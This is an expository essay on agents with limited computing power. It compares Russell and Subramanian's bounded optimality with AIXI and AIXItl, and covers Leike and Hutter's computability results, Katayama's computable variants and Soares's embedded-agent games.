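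Suppose an agent has two possible actions in each cycle, receives one of two percepts, and plans 20 cycles ahead in a known environment. A full search examines all 4<sup>20</sup> sequences of actions and percepts, or about 1.1 trillion. At a billion sequences per second, choosing each action takes about 18 minutes.

With a time limit added, a move earns nothing unless the agent makes it within one second. A full search 14 cycles ahead examines about 268 million sequences and takes 0.27 seconds. Searching 15 cycles ahead takes 1.07 seconds, which is slightly too long. The table compares these two planners with a program that follows a fixed rule and doesn't search. The rewards without a time limit are assumptions.

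| Program | Time per move | Reward per move, no clock | One-second limit | Limit of 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, 20 cycles | 18 minutes | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full search, 14 cycles | 0.27 seconds | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The planner that performs best with no time limit earns nothing under either limit. Faster hardware extends lookahead only slowly, because a computer must be four times as fast to look one more cycle ahead in the same time. The 20-cycle planner would need a computer about 1,100 times as fast to meet the one-second limit.

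An agent that doesn't know its environment has even more to compute. Hutter considers a mixture of all environments whose programs have at most *l* bits, which multiplies the work by about 2<sup>*l*</sup>. Allowing programs of up to ten bits adds as much work as five more cycles of lookahead, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 4<sup>5</sup>, so the deepest full search that meets the one-second limit falls from 14 cycles to 9.

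These figures apply only to full searches. A program that skips hopeless sequences or reuses its earlier work might look much further ahead in the same second. Hutter remarks that a brute-force chess program plays very poorly if it has only a reasonable amount of time. Finding out what is best under a time limit requires comparing programs of every kind.

### Choosing the best program

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) bases a definition of optimality on this comparison. In their model, time passes in fixed steps. At each step the agent's machine, *M*, reads the latest percept, runs the program for a limited number of instructions and produces an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision by then, the agent does nothing and the world moves to the next step anyway, whereas in Hutter's model the world doesn't change until the agent acts.

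Let *L*<sub>*M*</sub> be the set of programs that *M* can run. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the utility that program *l* earns on average over a set **E** of environments, each with a given probability. A bounded-optimal program has the highest value in that set:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \,\in\, L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Russell and Subramanian contrast this with perfect rationality, which requires the highest value among all functions *f* from percept histories to actions:

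$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

AIXI is an optimum of the second kind. It may be that no program on *M* can implement a perfectly rational agent, because the program would have to produce every action on time. Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible if some program on *M* produces all its actions on time. Feasibility is stricter than computability, which requires only that a program eventually return the right answer.

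Russell and Subramanian use tournament chess as an example. A program that searches to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Since the number is finite, at least one program must have the highest expected score against a given population of grandmasters. Any such program is bounded-optimal, although they do not identify one.

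The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that an agent should maximize expected utility after allowing for what it loses by deliberating, which requires it to choose how much to think about each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that deciding what to compute also takes computation, often more than the original decision. A designer who chooses a whole program avoids this regress, because the program already contains a method for deciding when to stop thinking.

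A limit on computing can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. If players with unlimited computing power play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is their only equilibrium strategy. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory. If each player's number of possible states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

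### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked out their definition in full for a machine that sorts mail. The machine scans the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. When a signal marks the arrival of the next letter, the machine must act on the best answer it has.

The machine has several procedures for reading an address. Each has a run time and a quality, which here is the probability of choosing the right bin. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out, the machine uses the answer from the best procedure it has completed. The table gives the value of four programs under three kinds of deadline, using the run times and qualities from one of Russell and Subramanian's examples.

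| Program | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds | Deadline at 3 seconds (probability 0.6) or 8 seconds (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast procedure (2 seconds, quality 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Medium procedure (5 seconds, quality 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Slow procedure (7 seconds, quality 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

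If the machine knows the deadline, the best program runs the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If it doesn't, running two procedures may be better than running any single one. In the last column, the fast procedure provides an answer in case the deadline comes early, and the medium one improves on that answer if there is time.

Trying every list could take far too long. Russell and Subramanian prove that the designer needs to consider only lists that put the procedures in order of increasing quality, but 40 procedures still allow about 1.1 trillion of these. Their algorithm builds the best long lists out of the best short ones. Its running time is proportional to *n*²*L*, where *n* is the number of procedures and *L* is their total run time. For 40 procedures with run times of 1 to 40 seconds, *n*²*L* is about 1.3 million. The designer does this work before the machine starts,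 so it doesn't count against the deadline.

In a simulation, Russell and Subramanian compared the best list of neural networks with the best single network. When about six letters arrived per minute, the list performed about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable.

The designer does not need to know the procedures' exact qualities. If learning produces procedures within 0.02 of the best available and estimates their qualities to within 0.01, then with high probability the resulting program's value is at most 0.04 below that of the bounded-optimal program.

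### Allowing for a faster machine

The mail sorter is a very simple agent, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when the set of possible programs is larger. They therefore propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* meets it if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*<sub>0</sub> such that

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \;\ge\; V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}) \quad\text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

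Here *n* measures the complexity of an environment, *V*<sup>\*</sup> is a program's worst value among environments of that complexity, and *kM* is a version of *M* that runs *k* times as fast. The program may waste time, but only as much as a fixed increase in speed can make up for.

The weaker standard makes it possible to build one program for many deadlines. Russell and Subramanian take programs that are good for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more seconds and run them one after another. If a rival program has an answer after 5 seconds, the combined program has a comparable one when its 8-second stage ends, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds after the start. A machine four times as fast reaches that point in less than 4 seconds. The same factor of four is enough for any deadline if the component programs are optimal on the original machine.

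A full search doesn't meet even this standard if more complex environments require more lookahead. A computer 1,100 times as fast would let the 20-cycle planner finish on time, but each additional cycle multiplies the required speed by four. No fixed *k* is large enough if some other program keeps earning a reasonable reward on time as the environments grow more complex.

### The agent Hutter would have liked to build

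Hutter also described an ideal time-limited agent, which would need at most time *t* per cycle and be at least as intelligent as every other agent within that limit. He writes that constructing it would reach "the final goal", if AI is possible at all. But he warns that it may not exist, just as no probability distribution computable within time *t* is universal for all the others.

Under Hutter's order of intelligence, the best agent has to do at least as well as every other agent after every history. Suppose a chess program has room for one table of perfect endgame moves, either for rook endings or for queen endings. Each version is better in some positions, so neither ranks above the other, and there may be no program of the same size that matches both. AIXI can choose the best action after each history separately because it has unlimited time and memory. Bounded optimality compares programs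 only by their average value from the start, so a finite set of programs always contains an optimum.

Hutter's limit also differs from a clock in the environment, because an agent loses no reward by using the full time *t* in every cycle. Hutter settled for AIXItl, a computable agent that takes much longer per cycle than the programs it is compared with.

### Which claims imply which

The different claims of optimality should be compared using the same environments, weights and measure of reward. If each interaction cycle is one tick of a clock and doing nothing is one of the available actions, then a deadline is part of the environment and AIXI's formula applies unchanged. But AIXI is still assumed to have the right action ready at every tick, however much computation the choice requires.

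Let Π be the set of all policies and *F* the set of those that some program on the machine follows on time. Every policy in *F* is also in Π, so

$$\max_{\pi\in F} V_\xi^{\pi} \;\le\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi} V_\xi^{\pi} \;=\; V_\xi^{\text{AIXI}}$$

AIXI's value is therefore an upper limit on what any program can earn on average, but it doesn't determine which program earns the most or how close that program comes to the limit. AIXI's optimality doesn't imply bounded optimality because its policy is not in *F*. If it were, it would be the best policy there too, and a program that followed it would be bounded-optimal.

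Bounded optimality doesn't imply Bayes-optimality either. Under the one-second limit, the 14-cycle search is the best of the three programs in the table. But it isn't Bayes-optimal, because a policy that made the 20-cycle search's moves instantly would earn 1.0 per move instead of 0.8. A Bayes-optimal policy is also bounded-optimal if it is easy enough to compute. In the two-button game, for example, an ordinary computer has plenty of time to switch buttons after a failure.

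Pareto optimality over all computable environments is weaker than both, because every policy has it. It therefore doesn't distinguish the bounded-optimal program from one that never finishes choosing a move.

In a smaller class the bounded-optimal program may fail. For example, if the class contains only the timed game, the instant 20-cycle policy does better there than the 14-cycle search. But if the comparison is limited to programs the machine can run and every environment has a positive weight, a bounded-optimal program always passes, by the same proof Hutter gives for AIXI.

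The earlier example of a world that runs the agent's own program shows that no program, including a bounded-optimal one, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

AIXI's policy would be outside *F* even if the machine were arbitrarily fast. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove by contradiction that no program computes AIXI, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

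1. Suppose that a program computes AIXI's policy. Build a world μ that runs this program alongside the agent. As long as the agent does what the program does, μ gives a reward of 0. After the first departure, it gives 1 in every cycle. Since the program is computable, μ is too, so it has some positive weight *w* in the mixture.
2. Put AIXI in μ. It follows its own policy and receives nothing. Its forecasts along its own history become accurate, so the value it expects falls towards 0 and eventually below *w*.
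3. By then μ has predicted every percept correctly, so it still has a weight of at least *w*. Departing from the policy would have a value of 1 in μ, and therefore at least *w* in the mixture.
4. AIXI would then be passing up an action with a higher value in the mixture, which contradicts its definition.

The result needs qualifying if AIXI has a fixed lifetime, because there are then only finitely many different policies, and each is a finite table that some program could store. With two possible percepts per cycle, the table has about 10<sup>15</sup> one-bit entries for a lifetime of 50 cycles, which would fit in about 140 terabytes, and about 10<sup>30</sup> entries for 100 cycles. A program with the right table would follow AIXI's policy, but no single program produces the right table for every lifetime.

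Leike and Hutter measure how incomputable AIXI is with the arithmetical hierarchy, a scale of increasingly hard problems. On level 1, a program gives the right answer and stops. On level 2, which they call limit computable, a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Deciding whether another program ever halts is on this level, because a program can start with the answer "no", run the other program, and switch to "yes" if that program halts. On level 3, the revising program can also consult an oracle that answers all such halting questions, and on level 4 it needs a stronger oracle.

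The table shows the highest level that each agent can require. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the best possible.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, in a known computable environment | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with discounting, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

Exact optimality is harder because of ties. If two actions seem equally good, improving the approximations of their values may never show whether the values are equal or differ slightly. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε can choose either one.

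The original definition of AIXI with discounting has a separate problem. It counts rewards only in histories that continue forever, but some environments in AIXI's class may stop producing percepts. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then rewards of 0 forever. Under the original definition, an agent that knew this environment would take the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts the reward of 1, and it also makes an ε-optimal version of AIXI limit computable.

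*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) called AIXI's action asymptotically computable, meaning that an algorithm's trial actions eventually converge to the right one. Leike and Hutter's results support this for ε-optimal agents that have a fixed lifetime or use the revised definition. Under the original definition, even the ε-optimal version with discounting is above level 2 for some universal machines.

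Accepting a small loss doesn't always make AIXI computable, either. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine for which any policy within 1/9 of the best value must solve the halting problem. They add an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture until the observations encode a number *n*. One action then gives reward ½ forever. The other gives reward 1 forever if the *n*th program halts, and otherwise the environment eventually ends. This environment has enough weight that the wrong choice lowers the value by at least 1/8.

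Even a limit-computable agent has no guarantee for a particular deadline. Its operator can stop the computation after one second and use the current answer, but nobody knows whether that answer is close to the best one. The same is true of the limit-computable version of BayesExp in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, although that version is weakly asymptotically optimal. Hutter wrote in 2000 that the convergence of AIXI's trial actions is too slow for direct practical use.

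### A theorem about running time

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) proves that an algorithm is nearly as fast as possible for precisely specified problems, such as multiplying two matrices. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that "well-defined" here means that solutions can be proved correct and have provable time limits that are quick to compute.

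The specification is a program *p*<sup>\*</sup> that may be very slow. Let *p* be any program that provably computes the same function, and let *t*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*) be a provable limit on its running time for input *x*. Hutter's algorithm *M*<sub>*p*\*</sub> then satisfies

$$\text{time}_{M_{p^*}}(x) \;\le\; 5\, t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

The middle term contains the time needed to calculate the limit *t*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*), which is often short. The constants *d*<sub>*p*</sub> and *c*<sub>*p*</sub> depend on the program *p* but not on the input. Nobody has to know *p* or its proof beforehand, because the algorithm finds them while it runs. It does three things at once:

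- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for one which shows that some program computes the right function within some time limit.
- It spends 10% calculating these time limits for the input in question.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the program finishes.

Restarting a program with twice as many steps multiplies the running time by at most four. Since this part of the algorithm gets 80% of the time, the overall factor is 4/0.8 = 5. An older method, Levin search, runs all programs in parallel and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. It can take 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long as an *l*-bit program, or about 10<sup>15</sup> times as long if the program has 50 bits.

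Hutter's algorithm has to ignore programs that lack a proof. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones, and the restriction avoids this difficulty.

The standard way to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ steps. If a provably correct program needed only *d* · *n*² log *n* steps, for some constant *d*, Hutter's algorithm would need at most 5*d* · *n*² log *n* steps plus a term that doesn't grow with *n*, even if nobody had discovered the faster program.

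That last term is enormous. Hutter gives the constants as

$$d_p = 40\cdot 2^{\,\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40\cdot 2^{\,\ell(\text{proof})+1}\cdot O\big(\ell(\text{proof})^2\big)$$

where ℓ is length in bits. If the program and its time limit have 100 bits in total, *d*<sub>*p*</sub> is about 5 × 10<sup>31</sup>. A proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as a sentence of 125 characters, makes *c*<sub>*p*</sub> larger than 10<sup>300</sup>. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and warns that notation which hides constants can be severely misleading.

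Unlike AIXI's theorems, this theorem counts computation steps, but it can't make AIXI fast because it requires a program that computes the desired function, and no program computes AIXI's policy. It does apply to the 20-cycle search in a known environment, where Hutter's algorithm might find a faster equivalent program. But the constants are so large that the guarantee is useless for a one-second deadline. Hutter adds that for poorly specified problems the theorem does "not help at all".

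### Objections to bounded optimality

Which program is bounded optimal depends on the machine it runs on. In the timed game, shortening the limit from 1 second to 0.1 seconds makes the fixed rule the best of the three programs, and so does making the computer ten times slower. Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs remain good over a fairly wide range of speeds, as long as the machine is neither very weak nor powerful enough to compute perfect decisions. Dependence on the machine seems acceptable to an engineer programming a particular one, but it means that no single agent is best on all machines.

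Bounded optimality also depends on a distribution of environments, which plays the same role as AIXI's prior. If the distribution gives large weight to worlds where pressing the right button even once leads to hell, a program that always presses left can be bounded-optimal. The time limit does not prevent this. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter avoids the problem because its designer can observe how often letters arrive and how accurately each procedure reads them. No comparable data exist for all computable environments.

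Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring extended the idea to agents that are part of their environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes their model, in which the environment computes the agent and may replace its program and hardware at every step. The optimal agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, that leads to the highest expected utility. This definition no longer requires a fixed machine, but the optimal program depends on ρ, the probability that the environment turns one agent into another. Orseau and Ring equate ρ with the universe we live in and admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

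Finding the best program may also be impossible in practice. A machine with 8 megabytes of program memory has far too many programs to test one by one, and the methods that work for the mail sorter depend on its simple structure. Hutter notes that a program's value is uncomputable when the environments are those of AIXI's mixture, so testing even a single program is a problem. Genewein and colleagues call the incomputability of both AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score "the big crux". A bounded-optimal program could at least run on its machine if someone found it, but the definition of bounded optimality doesn't include the time needed to find it.

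## AIXItl and what is proved about Hutter's time-bounded agent

People often describe AIXItl, Hutter's computable agent, with a phrase that suggests much more than he proved. The abstract of *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) calls it "still superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent", which sounds like a promise of bounded optimality. Here *t* limits the computing steps a program may take per cycle, and *l* limits the program's length in bits. The abstract of Hutter's first report, from earlier the same year, more carefully says "effectively more intelligent", where "effectively" refers to an order of agents that doesn't compare the rewards they earn.

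### Limiting the environments

*From Grind to Grasp* notes that Hutter considered bounds both on the models of the environment and on the agent's policies. He tried the environments first. The time-limited mixture contains only environments ρ whose programs have at most *l* bits and run in at most *t* steps:

$$\xi^{tl} = \sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\ \text{time}(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho$$

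As both limits grow, this becomes the ordinary mixture. Hutter thinks the restriction is harmless for many problems, because the rule behind a number sequence or a set of classified examples is often quick to compute once known. He is less sure about games, where the environment is itself a complicated player, and he gives the chemistry of biomolecules as a clear example of an environment that is slow to compute.

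Planning with this mixture takes longer by a factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup>, but Hutter expects an agent that uses it to outperform every agent that picks one environment from the list and does a full search in it. In chess, those other agents are the brute-force programs that Hutter considers very poor players. The comparison leaves out every program that searches more cleverly. Hutter concludes that the agent would be "practically useless" for chess even if the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> did not matter.

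The same idea works better for prediction, because guessing the next bit requires no planning and calculating the probabilities takes about as long as making the guess. The comparison then includes every predictor within the limits that restarts its calculation for each bit.

### Limiting the policies

AIXItl limits the length and computation time of policies. Any program of at most *l* bits that chooses an action within *t* steps is a candidate, however it makes its choice. The basic plan is to run all of these programs in every cycle and take the best action that any of them suggests. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. The difficulty is identifying the best suggestion. Ideally, the programs would be compared by their expected reward in the mixture, *V*<sub>ξ</sub><sup>*p*</sup>(*h*), but no computer can calculate that.

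Hutter's solution is to require two outputs from each program. One is an action. The other is a number *w*, which is the program's claim about the reward it would earn in the mixture if it chose every action from now on. To keep a bad program from winning with a claim of a million, he accepts only programs that never overrate themselves. He calls such a program a valid approximation:

$$w^p(h) \;\le\; V_\xi^p(h) \quad\text{for every history } h$$

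A program can meet this condition because it can approach the value from below. The value is a weighted sum over environment programs, so if no reward is negative, leaving out programs cannot increase the sum. Suppose a policy has found one 10-bit environment program that fits the history and would give it a total reward of 512. It can safely claim 512/1,024, or 0.5. If it then finds a 12-bit program that fits the history and would give it 1,024, it can add 1,024/4,096, or 0.25. A policy that has found no such program can claim 0.

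Short environment programs carry the most weight, but some are very slow. In a shortcut Hutter describes, a policy that can prove a longer, faster program behaves identically to a short one can calculate its reward with the fast program and still count the weight of the short one.

The whole algorithm has a third limit, *l*<sub>P</sub>, on the length of proofs. It begins with three steps of preparation:

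1. Write down every string of *l*<sub>P</sub> bits and check whether it is a proof that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs for which there is a proof.
2. Discard those longer than *l* bits.
3. Give each remaining program a timer. If it hasn't answered after *t* steps in some cycle, stop it, set its claim to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.

The agent then repeats three more steps in every cycle:

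4. Run all the remaining programs on the actual history. Each continues from its own earlier calculations, so it doesn't have to start again.
5. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Many of the programs would have output different actions from some of those in the history. AIXItl still runs these programs, because one that output bad actions for a hundred cycles may output the best action in the next.

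### The theorem

Hutter's optimality theorem for AIXItl, which is Theorem 14 in his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, concerns any program *p* that satisfies three conditions:

- It has at most *l* bits.
- It takes at most *t* steps per cycle.
- There is a proof of at most *l*<sub>P</sub> bits that it is a valid approximation.

For every such program, AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent", which Hutter defines as follows:

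$$w^{\text{AIXI}tl}(h) \;\ge\; w^{p}(h) \quad\text{for every history } h$$

AIXItl's claim here means the claim of whichever program it follows. The proof is that if *p* meets the conditions, it is one of the programs AIXItl runs, and AIXItl always follows the one with the highest claim.

AIXItl's own program is short, because it needs little more than the three limits, but its running time is enormous:

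$$\text{setup: } O\big(l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{each cycle: } O\big(2^{l}\cdot t\big)$$

Suppose each program gets one second and the machine runs them one after another. The table ignores constant factors, and its times are upper limits because AIXItl runs only programs that come with a proof.

| Maximum program length | Number of programs | Time for one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | About 1,000 | 17 minutes |
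| 20 bits | About 1 million | 12 days |
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 60 bits | About 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 billion years |

The universe is about 14 billion years old, and 60 bits is only enough for seven characters of text.

Hutter acknowledges that, for any reasonable number of cycles, the setup takes far longer than everything that follows. A proof about a program has to include the program, so *l*<sub>P</sub> must be larger than *l*, and it is usually much larger. Even with proofs of only 200 bits, or 25 characters, the formula gives about 6 × 10<sup>64</sup> steps for the setup.

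AIXItl therefore outperforms programs that take time *t* by using vastly more time than *t*, so it isn't in the class it is compared with. In the timed game from the previous section, the 14-cycle search needs 0.27 seconds per move and earns 0.8 under the one-second limit. If AIXItl gave 0.27 seconds to each of the million or so programs of up to 20 bits, it could take more than three days per move and would earn nothing. Running all the programs at once on a million computers would solve this, but AIXItl would then be using a million computers while the search used one.

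Later in the same text, Hutter describes the result more accurately than in his abstracts, writing that AIXItl can do every job as well as the best agent within the limits, "apart from time factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> and a huge offset time". This description still omits the difference between a program's claimed reward and its actual reward.

### Claimed reward and actual reward

Validity ensures that a program's estimate of its own expected reward is never too high, but the estimate can still be too low. Suppose AIXItl has three programs to choose from in some cycle.

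| Program | Expected reward in the mixture | Highest claim it can justify in time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

AIXItl follows B. In the order of intelligence that Hutter defined for AIXI, which uses expected reward, A would rank above B after this history, but the order he uses for AIXItl reverses them. The theorem is true in this example even though an agent that ran A would expect almost twice as much reward as AIXItl.

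AIXItl may receive less reward than the program it follows has claimed. Hutter's definition limits a program's claim in each cycle but doesn't require its claims to be consistent over time. For example, A might have a plan that begins with several cycles without reward. In the first cycle A can justify a claim of 9, and AIXItl follows it. In the second cycle the plan is still worth 9, but A's calculation is too slow and it claims only 2. AIXItl switches to B, abandons the plan, and can now expect 5. Each claim was valid on the assumption that the program making it would stay in control. AIXItl can switch programs in any cycle, so the theorem gives no lower limit on the reward it will receive.

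More computing time also has an uncertain effect on AIXItl's expected reward. Genewein and colleagues state that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. With larger limits, AIXItl still runs all its earlier programs, so its highest claim after a given history cannot fall. But suppose a larger *t* allows a new program, D, to justify a claim of 4.2, and D is worth 4.5. AIXItl now follows D instead of B, so its claim rises from 4 to 4.2 while its expected reward falls from 5 to 4.5.

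The difference between AIXItl and AIXI should disappear as the limits on time and program length grow. A program can approximate the highest possible value for *i* steps and then output the result as its claimed value. Hutter points out that all such programs are provably valid, and that their claimed values approach AIXI's value as *i* grows. In December 2000, he stated that AIXItl converges to AIXI's behaviour as the limits grow, but in the 2003 text he only expects this to happen, "in some sense".

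The claims are about reward in the mixture, so they also depend on the prior, which neither the proofs nor the time limit corrects. Under the dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01, a valid program's claim for pressing the right-hand button first cannot exceed 0.01. AIXItl will press the left-hand button once some program can justify a higher claim for that action.

### The limitations Hutter lists

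Hutter lists the theorem's weaknesses after stating it. He acknowledges that the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> is a well-known drawback of methods that run every program, and adds that the setup time further limits the result's practical significance.

Hutter next makes the point that A illustrates, which is that some programs may produce good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them. He doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, a good decision can be made without any process of justification. But he concedes that this process may not translate into an estimate of expected reward in the mixture. This concession seems important because a strong chess program justifies its moves by scoring positions, and those scores fall far short of a proved lower bound on reward averaged over all computable environments.

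The programs must also be able to continue what other programs have started. Hutter gives the example of taking over another player's chess game, which is usually very difficult, although replacing a player between games is easy. He therefore expects little trouble in environments that consist of separate episodes, but he doesn't offer a solution for other environments.

Finally, a program may be a valid approximation even if no proof of this exists, or the shortest proof may be longer than *l*<sub>P</sub>. AIXItl ignores such a program, however good it is.

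Hutter still sees a resemblance between AIXItl and a person who considers several possible reactions, estimates their consequences in the time available, and picks the best. He considers AIXItl's blind search through proofs and programs inferior to human thinking only in computing time, not in the quality of its actions. The example of A and B counts against his claim about quality when the limits are fixed.

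Hutter considered AIXItl a first step. In his December 2000 paper, he noted that Levin search has the same factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> and has still been applied successfully, so AIXItl might work directly in toy environments. He expected that removing the factor without giving up universality would be very difficult. His fastest algorithm for well-defined problems, which grew out of the work on AIXItl, removes the factor in theory but has an even larger additive constant.

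### Katayama's "more powerful" variants

Susumu Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (*Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, 2019) proposes a different computable agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI). Katayama calls UCAI "more powerful" in the sense that it considers a wider class of environments than AIXItl does. He does not prove that it earns more reward in a given time.

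Katayama describes AIXItl as an agent that limits the length and running time of environment programs. That description fits Hutter's time-limited mixture, whereas AIXItl itself limits the length and running time of policies. Katayama is therefore comparing against the mixture-based agent, which Hutter found useless for chess.

UCAI has no limit on length and no timer. Katayama deals separately with the endless programs, the infinite sum and the ties that stand in the way of computing AIXI:

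- He writes the environments in a language whose programs always finish, such as a typed lambda calculus.
- Because longer programs have less weight, the agent can calculate an action's value to three digits, or to three hundred, by running finitely many of them.
- He reduces the weight of each program by a random amount, at most one part in 2<sup>64</sup>. With probability 1, this prevents accidental ties between actions.

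Katayama proves that UCAI can compute every action's value to any desired precision, and that with the random changes it finds the best action with probability 1. This is stronger than limit computability, because a digit never changes once the agent has computed it. But UCAI's class of environments is smaller than AIXI's, because no language whose programs always finish can express every computable environment. Katayama thinks the loss is acceptable, since the real world doesn't have to complete an unlimited calculation between one action and the next percept.

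He also argues that UCAI has an advantage under a deadline. It calculates values digit by digit, so at the deadline it can choose at random among the actions that are best to the precision reached so far. It also skips the longer environment programs whenever the shorter ones have already determined the choice, so it may get through more programs than an agent that gives each a fixed time. He admits that the time saved is unpredictable. UCAI still has to simulate the world many times in every cycle, on a computer far less parallel than the world. He has no theorem about how good its action will be after one second.

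### An AIXItl inside its own world

In 2014, Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, criticized the phrase about superiority on different grounds. Hutter's theorem assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. A real AIXItl would be a physical machine, and other parts of the world could respond to its program or its waste heat.

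Soares built a game in a simulated grid world to show this. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if Rob commits first. Omega is too simple to simulate Rob's program, so it reads the first eight registers, or memory slots, of Rob's computer and drops its cargo only if they contain a short, obvious program that will drop Rob's. Rob can then pick up the $100 cargo and carry it home.

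A small fixed program that Soares supplied does this every time. AIXItl never can, however large it is and however often it plays, because it controls only the register that holds its next action. Its own program determines the contents of the other registers, and Omega requires different contents there. Soares concludes that AIXItl isn't superior to every agent with the same limits when the agents are inside their environment.

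His second game doesn't involve reading code. Rob and Omega get 2 points each if both cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but he must first do a long calculation to find out how. The calculation heats up his computer, and Omega refuses to cooperate if the computer is hot, so both get 1. A sensible Rob would skip the calculation and get 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle whatever the situation, so it heats up the computer and gets 1.

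Several commenters blamed the wiring, objecting that AIXItl could write the program Omega wants if its output could change all of Rob's registers. Soares replied that the machine would then no longer be AIXItl after its first step, and the theorems would not apply to it. To get around this, one commenter suggested that the machine save a copy of AIXItl, run the program that AIXItl outputs until it finishes, and then restore the copy. Writing a program would then be just another action for AIXItl. This seems a good answer to the first game, provided that Omega allows the saved copy, but it doesn't help with the heat.

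Another objection was that Soares's small program wins because its author knew the rules, while an agent that started out not knowing them and could rewrite itself would probably break itself long before learning what Omega wanted. Others pointed out that people can't rewrite their brains or stop giving off heat either. Soares answered that an ideal agent should win anyway, and that he only wanted to show that AIXItl is not ideal. One commenter noted that the phrase had been too strong to begin with, because AIXItl is superior only to programs that have a suitable proof, which AIXItl itself lacks.

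Wyeth, who also defended AIXI against the results on bad priors, later replied to Soares that no program implements AIXI, so nobody could inspect its code, and that an approximation's performance depends on its design. He compares the first game to a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. Most people would fail that test too, although they could influence the scan a little by choosing what to think about. Wyeth suggests giving an AIXI approximation the same ability. An inner agent would choose which calculations an outer layer performs and observe the results along with its ordinary percepts. He thinks this would bring it to about human level at such games, but he has not proved anything about the combined agent.

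Wyeth also says that situations like these almost never occur in practice, which may be true of opponents who read an agent's code but isn't true of computing time. Computing time affects the outcome whenever the environment keeps changing while the agent computes, and AIXItl can then lose to a much simpler program even if no one inspects its registers.

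## Whether an unbounded optimum is a guide to agents with limited computing

AIXI's value is the upper limit on the average reward any program can earn under the universal prior. AIXI's defenders think this limit can also guide design, because better programs should come closer to it. Critics think that an agent that can't finish its calculations faces a different problem, and that studying one that always finishes them is of little help.

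### The upper bound and the lookup table

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI to reason about AI systems far more capable than people. Extrapolating from today's systems is risky because later ones may work differently, but no later system can have a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI. For a fair comparison, AIXI must have the same training data as the other system. A specialised program may still do better on a narrow set of tasks, but AIXI eventually does better as the set widens towards all computable tasks.

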